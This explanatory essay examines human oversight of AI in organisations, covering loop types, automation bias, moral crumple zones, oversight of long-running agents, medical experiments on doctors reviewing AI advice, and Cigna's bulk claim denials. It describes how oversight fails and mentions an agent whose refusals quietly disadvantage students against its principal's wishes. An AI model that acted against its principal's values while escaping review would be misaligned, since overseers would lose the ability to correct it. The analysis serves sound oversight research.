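# Human oversight of AI in organisational decisions: coordination, judgement and accountability

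## What human oversight means and why it is thought necessary

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and approve, correct or stop it. Organisations rely on it when they let AI draft documents, recommend decisions, negotiate or coordinate work, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses classed as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign somebody to monitor the system and intervene. Under this definition, oversight succeeds if harm becomes rarer or less severe.

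Suppose a city's housing office uses an AI system to answer people who apply for help with their rent. The system reads an application, works out the household's income and drafts a refusal because the income is over the limit. A caseworker reads the letter, finds it clear and polite, and approves it, and it goes out under her name. Three weeks later the applicant phones, and the office learns that the system had counted a one-off payment of back wages as monthly income. The family had qualified all along. The caseworker oversaw this decision in the sense that nothing left the office without her approval, but it is much less clear what she contributed, whether she could have contributed anything, and whether the mistake is hers.

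### Kinds of loop

The caseworker is a *human in the loop* because the AI's output takes effect only after she approves it. If the system sent letters by itself while she watched on a screen and could step in, she would be a *human on the loop*. Some writers add a more distant position, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls *over the loop*, where a person sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. This works for very large numbers of decisions but reveals harm to individuals late.

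These labels describe where a person stands, but not how much she can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a sharper test for that. It uses the oracle machine from the mathematical theory of computation, which is an idealised computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. In the paper's version, the person is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. The option to halt the machine, so that it produces no result, does not count.

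That gives three kinds of set-up. In *trivial monitoring* the machine makes no real queries. Its output depends only on its input, and the person can let the output through or stop it. In *endpoint action* the machine makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. In *involved interaction* it makes several, with no limit fixed beforehand, and computes further after each answer. (Mathematicians call the second pattern a many-one reduction and the third a Turing reduction.) A route planner, for example, can show the driver one route to accept or refuse, show several to choose from, or work through the trip with the driver, from the choice of destination to the number of stops.

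The caseworker can only press Approve or Reject, so by this test she is doing trivial monitoring, although everyone in the office would describe her as in the loop. Choosing between granting, refusing and asking for payslips would be endpoint action. If the system had prompted her to confirm, before calculating, whether the large payment in March was a regular one, that would have been the start of an involved interaction, and it would probably have caught the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call the bare power to stop a system a crucial safety role. It is useful when a machine is about to hurt someone, but less useful for a rent application, because stopping the process leaves the family without rent money.

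Twenty yes-or-no questions are easier for a person to answer than one menu of 2^20 options (over a million), and each question shows a little of what the machine is doing. But after a long exchange it is hard to tell whose contribution produced the result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. That seems right for most workplaces, but it may be too strong as a general claim, since an office could sometimes rerun a case with one answer changed and see what difference it made.

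### Three arguments for keeping a person involved

People defend human oversight for different reasons and often treat those reasons as one. Distinguishing them is useful because evidence that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

The *competence argument* is that people should stay involved because they catch errors or decide better. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, explain that this appeals to regulators because algorithms are fast and consistent but brittle, and can fail when a task changes slightly, while people bring context and flexibility. Regulators hope to get the best of both, but the article warns that the result can easily be the worst of both, with slow people holding up a fast machine and human bias making it less consistent. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives a more modest version of the argument, in which people accept a reliable system's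 advice by default, but someone is still needed to notice when the usual grounds for trusting it have failed in a particular case.

The competence argument is a claim about results, so it can be tested by comparing the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, stresses that improving on unaided people is different from improving on the best available arrangement, which may be the AI alone. The argument gains support if reviewers correct wrong outputs more often than they spoil right ones. Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file are evidence against it, as are corrections that make matters worse. The argument also weakens as a system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and a person is less likely to be able to catch those that remain.

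The *authority argument* is that people should stay involved because only they are entitled to set goals and settle conflicts of interest. If the housing office has money for 400 families and 600 qualify, someone must choose whether families with children or disabled tenants come first, and no calculation makes that choice correct. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) separates safety, the avoidance of certain harms, from legitimacy, which is about whether a decision has standing. A system could classify every benefit claim correctly while the claimants had no way to challenge the rule. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) puts the point sociologically: people recognise authority when decisions appear reasoned, authored and answerable, and a correct decision without comprehensible reasons still looks arbitrary to them. (The word "appear" should give some pause. An office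 can manufacture appearances.)

Accuracy figures therefore cannot settle the authority argument. The argument would gain support if an AI resolved a trade-off that its *principal*, the person or organisation it acted for, had never decided or would have decided differently. It would be weakened if the people with the right to choose had already chosen, so that approving each output added nothing. The caseworker is close to this second situation, because she applies an income limit that the city council set and that she cannot change. The argument gives strong support for having people make the rule, but much weaker support for having someone approve each output.

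On the *answerability argument*, people should stay involved because someone must explain a decision, be sanctioned for it and make good the harm. Hill distinguishes accountability, the duty to give an account to a body that can question and judge it, from authority, the permission to commit an organisation. The argument gains support when an identifiable person gave real reasons after a failure, faced consequences and put things right, or was more careful beforehand because they expected to have to do so. It loses support when the person who signed off on the decision could not explain it, or bore the consequences of what others controlled.

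The accountability argument for an individual approver is also weaker if the victim would have fared just as well without one. A landlord answers for a faulty lift even though nobody approved each journey, and an employer might answer for its software in the same way. *Humanwashing* (2026) relays the harsher criticism that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then escape accountability for the damage.

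### Four conditions for effective oversight

All three arguments depend on the person in the loop being able to oversee the system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Whether the caseworker's Reject button gave her this power depends on what happened after she pressed it. If the rejected draft came back the next morning with the same income figure, the button was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to influence anything. She had a real option, though an unattractive one, if rejecting the draft led to a fresh calculation after half an hour of extra paperwork.

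*Epistemic access* means having sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation, including the risk and what one could do about it. The housing case most plainly fails this condition, because the caseworker saw a letter but not the bank statements behind it. Hill describes how such gaps can open even when every step is competent, through a process he calls "qualification attrition", in which caveats drop out as an analysis passes from one stage to the next. The system's working might have contained a note that March looked unusual. A drafting step aimed at a clean, readable letter would have removed the note, and the caseworker would have had no reason to suspect any doubt.

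*Self-control* means that the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out, which requires a clear head and enough attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The caseworker may have failed this condition too if the refusal was her seventieth letter that afternoon.

A person has *fitting intentions* for the role when she wants to reduce the risks and gives proper weight to the other interests at stake. The caseworker presumably wished the family no harm. But if her manager counts letters cleared per day, she also has an incentive to work quickly, which conflicts with reducing the risks. Even accountability can discourage good oversight. Someone who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output through because she expects to have trouble justifying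 the change.

Oversight can be more or less effective, and how effective it needs to be depends on the context. Still, the caseworker lacked the one fact she needed, so on this account her oversight was ineffective however conscientious she was. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, though they warn against reading this as a legal definition. On that view, because the caseworker had no access to the payment records, she was not morally responsible for failing to catch the error, even though her name is on the letter. Her *sign-off*, the formal approval of a piece of work and acceptance of responsibility for it, gave the office neither a check nor a person who could fairly take the blame. The four conditions barely address the authority argument, because someone could meet all of them and still have no right to decide who gets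 the money.

### Ironies of automation, automation bias and the moral crumple zone

Better screens and more training may not fix these problems, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave long before modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft where designers automated the work because they thought operators unreliable, then left those same operators to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed.

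Bainbridge argued that skills decay without use, so an operator who has only watched for months is no longer experienced. Taking over also requires a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Nobody, however motivated, can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making people keep a log does not help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The company also installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but now asks the operator to check that the computer is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

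An operator who once brought a process smoothly to a new level may lose that skill after a long spell of monitoring. When he takes over in an emergency, he can overshoot and set the process swinging around its target, without knowing whether the plant or his own control is at fault. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Not all of this applies to an office, where a letter can usually wait an hour, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when not rushed. But the "impossible task" also arises wherever an organisation uses AI because its judgements are better than those of the staff who approve them.

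*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. A driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign makes what psychologists call an error of commission; one who misses a turning because the system gave no prompt makes an error of omission. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational rather than lazy to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, and that a long run without bad consequences then breeds what psychologists call "learned carelessness". People are therefore more strongly tempted to stop checking a better system. Researchers have measured automation bias in doctors who check an AI's diagnosis. If the caseworker had the bank statement open in another window and approved the letter anyway, that looks like automation bias, and training or a slower procedure might help.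 If she had no statement to look at, greater vigilance would not have saved the family's application.

Both problems weaken the competence argument. The *moral crumple zone* poses a problem for the answerability argument. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology by letting the blame fall on the nearest human operator.

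One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the driver to do. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. The first warning reached the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is about the limit of human reaction time. The driver was held criminally liable. She was partly to blame, since she was looking down, allegedly at her phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning. The concept still applies because her share of the blame was out of proportion to her control. Uber had designed both the software and a job in which inattention was close to inevitable. Holding someone liable is therefore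 poor evidence, on its own, that answerability worked.

### Agents that act over long periods

Everything so far assumes a moment of decision, when a caseworker reads a letter on a screen and presses a button. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, without step-by-step instruction. An agent in the housing office might request documents, set deadlines, chase employers for payslips and close files for months. It is unclear at what point in this work the caseworker would make a decision.

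No single position for human oversight is satisfactory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the possible positions, from setting the goal to investigating an incident afterwards, and notes that each gives the person different information. Someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps, and someone who sees every step may miss the one among hundreds that matters. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the "approval fatigue" of users who grant permission so often that they stop paying attention to what they permit. They extend Bainbridge's irony to agents, arguing that long use erodes the critical skills that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and it acknowledges that some of the evidence on agents is early. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that stopping an agent or rolling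 back its work may not help once it has done something irreversible, and that close supervision reduces the autonomy for which the organisation wanted the agent.

The 2026 frameworks respond by moving human oversight away from individual actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve each step of a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with review in batches and looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI behaves across many cases, and compliance oversight that enforces laws and contracts. The housing error shows why systemic oversight matters. A system that misreads back wages once will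 probably misread them in every similar file. A caseworker reading one letter almost certainly could not see that pattern, which an analyst could find by reviewing a month of refusals.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They describe an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a researcher who leads a group. It has a decent reason for each meeting it declines. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mainly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The researcher would never have accepted that pattern, but approving any single refusal would not have revealed it to her. They propose that the principal write down beforehand what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it must weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to a person. Afterwards she inspects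 the record and revises the document. She therefore influences the agent's decisions mostly before it acts, although she learns much about them afterwards.

This suits the authority argument rather well, since the principal makes the choices that are hers and leaves the rest. It also changes the answerability argument. Baum and colleagues separate answering for a harm, which means giving reasons, from deserving blame for it. The principal must answer for harms her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. If the agent ignored what she wrote, the provider must answer as well, and neither's duty reduces the other's. By this reasoning, whoever set up the housing office's arrangement would face questions before the caseworker did.

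Baum and colleagues raise the problem of "oversight theatre", where an organisation can write the document and schedule the inspections as a ritual that changes nothing. Their account of responsibility is also limited to a single human principal. They say it needs further work before it applies to several principals who share oversight, or to a principal that is an institution, so it does not yet cover the housing office or most employers that use AI.

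## Doctors who check an AI's diagnosis

Researchers can test the competence argument directly in medicine by showing doctors cases with a known diagnosis and counting how often the doctors catch an AI's mistakes. The test is fairly generous, because doctors in these experiments can usually examine the evidence themselves, unlike the caseworker in the housing office, who never saw the bank statements.

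### An AI that got worse in stages

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a diagnostic system breaking down. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, looked at a visualisation of each, and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but edited the recommendations so that it was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with the visualisation of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

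The doctors classified 81.45% of the sounds correctly in the first block, compared with the AI's 90%. By the last block their accuracy had fallen to 58.33%, where chance was 50%. From the second block onwards they did better than the failing AI, so they must have overruled some of its mistakes, but they did worse than doctors working without any AI. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly during the experiment, so the doctors' decline came from following bad advice and not from harder sounds.

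Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

The experiment was simpler than clinical practice. The participants had no patient to examine, 37.5% were final-year medical students (although experience made no difference to the results), and everyone completed the four blocks in the same order. A real fault might come and go, or affect only some patients, which would probably make it harder to spot. Schlicker and colleagues also cannot tell how much of the final drop came from the wrong recommendations and how much from the mismatched pictures. The pictures probably don't explain the whole drop, because the unaided answers were based on the same mismatched recordings and stayed accurate.

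### Why forming a view first did not help

Requiring doctors to answer before they see the AI's recommendation is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which requires people to think a case through for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but in the last block the doctors who had answered first scored 52.08%, against 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation straight away. Scores varied widely within both groups, so this is weak evidence that forcing does harm, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

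The doctors went wrong by abandoning correct answers. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so anyone who changed an answer to agree with it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The doctors' confidence in their own first answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not drop until the fourth block.

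Deferring to the AI was reasonable given the information the doctors had. Suppose a doctor judges 80% of heart sounds correctly, believes the AI judges 96% correctly, and assumes her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the AI is right and the doctor wrong is 0.96 × 0.2, or 19.2%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.04 × 0.8, or 3.2%. The odds are therefore six to one in favour of the AI, whether or not she writes down her own answer first.

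The number of disagreements should have changed the doctors' views of the AI. A doctor with 80% accuracy would disagree with it about two or three sounds in the first block and about eight in the last. The doctors who answered first saw this evidence, yet two-thirds of them reported no decline in the AI's performance even when asked. The procedure made them form an opinion, but they never learned whether it was right.

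A trial with a language model also found no advantage in answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher than those who answered first, by 8.9 percentage points.

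The order also affected the AI's analysis, which was a poor check on the clinician's diagnoses when the AI had already seen them. Although the analysis was supposed to be independent, it included all three of those diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

### When review improves on the AI

Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer overturns a correct answer at rate *h* and corrects a wrong one at rate *c*. The final answer is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. Joint accuracy is therefore

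*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Here is what happens with a reviewer who overturns 5% of correct answers and corrects half of the wrong ones, for every 1,000 cases:

| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 86.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 47.5 | 92.8% |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 94.1% |

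The reviewer is equally good in every row. She makes the results of a 98% accurate AI worse because there are very few errors for her to correct and many correct answers that she might wrongly change.

Subtracting *a* from the joint accuracy gives the change that review makes, which is (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*. Review helps only if this is positive, so the condition is

*c*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*), or equivalently *a* < *c*/(*c* + *h*).

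The reviewer in the table breaks even with an AI that is right 90.9% of the time (0.5/0.55). To improve on an AI that is right 98% of the time, she would have to correct wrong answers at more than 49 times the rate at which she overturns right ones. If she corrected every error but still overturned 5% of correct answers, joint accuracy would be only 95.1%.

Being good at diagnosis is not enough for a reviewer, either. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines an AI that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors who manage 80%, and asks how often the doctors could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, a doctor who relied only on her own judgement, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would reject 20% of its right answers (*h* = 0.2) and correct 80% of its wrong ones (*c* = 0.8). Joint accuracy would be 80%, the same as if the hospital had no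 AI. To beat the AI's 90%, she would have to know when she is right and the AI is wrong.

The heart-sound experiment allows a rough estimate of both rates. In the last block the AI was never right, so the doctors' accuracy equals *c*, about 58%. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time and the doctors scored 81.45%, so they went against at least 9.5% of its correct recommendations, however well they handled the wrong ones. If *c* was already 58% in that block, *h* was about 16%, and these doctors could improve only on an AI that was right less than about 78% of the time. That fits the results, since they did worse than the AI when it was right 90% of the time and better when it was right 60% or 50% of the time.

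The results for mammograms are worse. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. At these rates, inexperienced readers would improve on the AI's accuracy only if it were right less than about 49% of the time, and very experienced readers only if it were right less than about 72% of the time. The problem predates current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* cites mammogram research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule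 between 33% and 48% of incorrect advice.

The formula has limits. It treats all mistakes alike, but missing a heart defect may be much worse than sending a healthy patient for another test. With the 98% AI, the reviewer in the table corrects 10 errors and creates 49, so she is still worth having if each error she corrects is at least five times as harmful as each one she creates. Overall accuracy can also hide discrimination if her overrides mostly harm one group of patients. Both *h* and *c* will probably fall as the AI improves, because people overrule a better system less often and the remaining errors are harder to catch.

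### People alone, AI alone and the two together

Experiments in other fields had already shown this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

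When choosing between fixed options, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19. The gain in creative work rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that a person can hand to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between them, as a doctor does when approving an AI's diagnosis.

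Who was better to begin with mattered even more. Combinations gained 0.46 over the better party when people outperformed the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In the formula, this means a higher ratio of *c* to *h*.

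Newer medical research reports more positive results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams, usually on short-term measures of a single task. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI assistance raised physicians' adjusted accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. These gains are compatible with the earlier losses because they are measured against doctors alone, an easier standard to beat than the AI alone. They are good evidence that AI helps doctors, but they don't show whether doctors improve on the AI's own diagnoses.

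In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly but not significantly above both groups of clinicians who used it. The clinicians still did better than those in an earlier trial with the same cases, reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. There, the model alone reached a median of 92%, but physicians with access to it did not score significantly higher than the 74% they reached with conventional resources. Everett and colleagues credit the better result to their structured comparison of the clinician's and the AI's analyses, which seems plausible because the model alone scored much the same in both trials. A good workflow can apparently help doctors make better use of the AI, but there is no sign that it made doctors and the AI together better than the AI alone. Models have also improved a great deal since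 GPT-4, which makes the AI alone harder to beat.

Doctors also make mistakes by ignoring good advice, as people do when they override an AI's sound proposals in bargaining. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI correctly identified every case of a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve, while cardiologists alone misdiagnosed 20.6%. With the AI's help, their reporting stayed much the same, particularly among the most experienced, although they worked faster and agreed with each other more. Ignoring good advice raises *h*, whereas automation bias lowers *c*. An organisation that warns its staff only about automation bias may encourage them to ignore good advice.

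### Loss of skill after routine use

In the formula, the reviewer's skill is also fixed, but skill may decline once an AI does part of the work, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a decline at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off according to the date.

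The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days with the AI, the rate was 25.3%. This was higher than the 22.4% that the endoscopists achieved without it in the same period, but lower than the 28.4% from before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate what AI adds to colonoscopy because doctors in the comparison group have already got used to having it. The same could be true of other studies that compare assisted doctors with unassisted ones.

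The study was observational, though, so factors other than AI may have contributed to the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients before and after were also different people, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand fell furthest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

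*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no lasting loss of skill. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it, which is no significant change. Inexperienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and were at 36.3% afterwards, but most of that remaining gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the endoscopists, some of whom did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase. Only six of the participants were experienced, so the trial could have missed a modest decline.

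The two results may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish endoscopists had become less attentive rather than less able, which would also better explain a drop within three months among people with an average of 27.6 years' experience. Reduced attention would still be a problem for oversight, because a reviewer has to be alert while the AI is in use. For beginners, the effect may even be positive. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of trainees who had learned with AI, though the study included only six endoscopists.

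Cognitive forcing might also help doctors keep their skills. Schlicker and colleagues point out that an independent assessment may preserve diagnostic ability even if it does not improve the decision at hand. For the same reason, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, recommend that doctors compare what they hear through a stethoscope with the machine's interpretation. Neither group has shown that its approach preserves skill.

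### Training, displays and selective referral

A defender of human review can reply that these experiments tested poor arrangements and that better ones would restore the benefit. The evidence for this is mixed and differs a good deal between the proposed arrangements.

General training in AI is not enough to protect doctors from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still did significantly worse than those who received correct ones. Teaching doctors to be more suspicious can also backfire. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, in which a person tries to tell wrong outputs from right ones. A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also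 raises more false alarms. If the share of AI errors the doctor corrects (*c*) rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of correct diagnoses the doctor wrongly overturns (*h*) rises from 0.05 to 0.15, accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time falls from 90.5% to 84.5%.

Feedback is more promising, because it lets people learn when the AI is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the Vaccaro analysis and found that only 10 included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone, by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally,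 so the better results could have another cause, and the 0.30 estimate is uncertain. Berger and colleagues also warn that late or unreliable feedback teaches people little. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow was cancer, so a hospital would probably have to mix in old cases with known outcomes.

An AI's explanations can make its wrong answers more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment on skin conditions in which explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians did not follow this pattern. Warnings helped physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 participants in which half of the AI's recommendations contained serious errors. Those who saw the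 AI's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendation alone. The ratings came from three other language models, so the trial is evidence that doctors make good use of a second automated check, but it does not show how much of the gain depended on having a doctor involved.

The arithmetic best supports selective referral. If the AI can flag the cases it is unsure of, a person can review only those, where the AI's accuracy is below the break-even point. For example, the 98% AI from the table might flag 100 of the 1,000 cases, containing 15 of its 20 errors. If the reviewer from the table checks only those 100, she corrects seven or eight errors and spoils about four correct answers, so accuracy rises to 98.3%. If she reviews every case, accuracy falls to 94.1%.

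Two experiments tested people on cases where an AI had low confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with help from an AI, and the best form of help was to show them the evidence it had found without its verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's judgement was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 low-confidence items, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly. Assistance based on the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 but brought no significant gain on the 76 it had answered incorrectly, where human help was most needed.

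Referring cases to people also cannot make up for weak reviewers. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases a company's AI agents must pass to people to reach a target level of reliability. When the assumed success rate of human review drops from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that go to people rises by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. In 311 of the 496 set-ups, the company can meet the target only by sending every case to people, so the AI no longer decides any of them.

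Referral depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its mistakes, but a malfunction can leave a system confidently wrong. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers watch for faults across many patients, for instance by tracking shifts in how often the AI reports a condition. This is sensible, but tracking that rate would have missed the worst failure in their experiment. In the last block, the AI called five of the ten heart sounds abnormal, which was the correct number, but those five were the normal ones. To catch such a fault, a hospital would need to test the system regularly on recordings with known diagnoses.

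## Health insurers whose doctors signed denials in bulk

The doctors in the diagnostic experiments examined each case before they accepted or overruled the AI. Patients in the United States have sued two health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, alleging that software made the decisions to refuse claims and that the insurers' doctors did not examine each case. Many states require an insurer's own doctor, called a medical director, to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds.

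### How Cigna's PxDx system worked

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system from internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which it would cover each. After treatment, software checked the procedure and diagnosis on each bill against this list. Cigna paid matching claims automatically. The software flagged the rest for refusal and passed them to a medical director, who signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. The patient then received a letter in the doctor's name stating that the treatment was not "medically necessary". One former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

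Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in bulk, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had worked full time on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each.

The system saved money by making claims cheaper to refuse. Normally, screening by a nurse and review by a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars per claim, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review of each claim would probably have cost more than that, so the plan made financial sense only if the doctors did very little reviewing.

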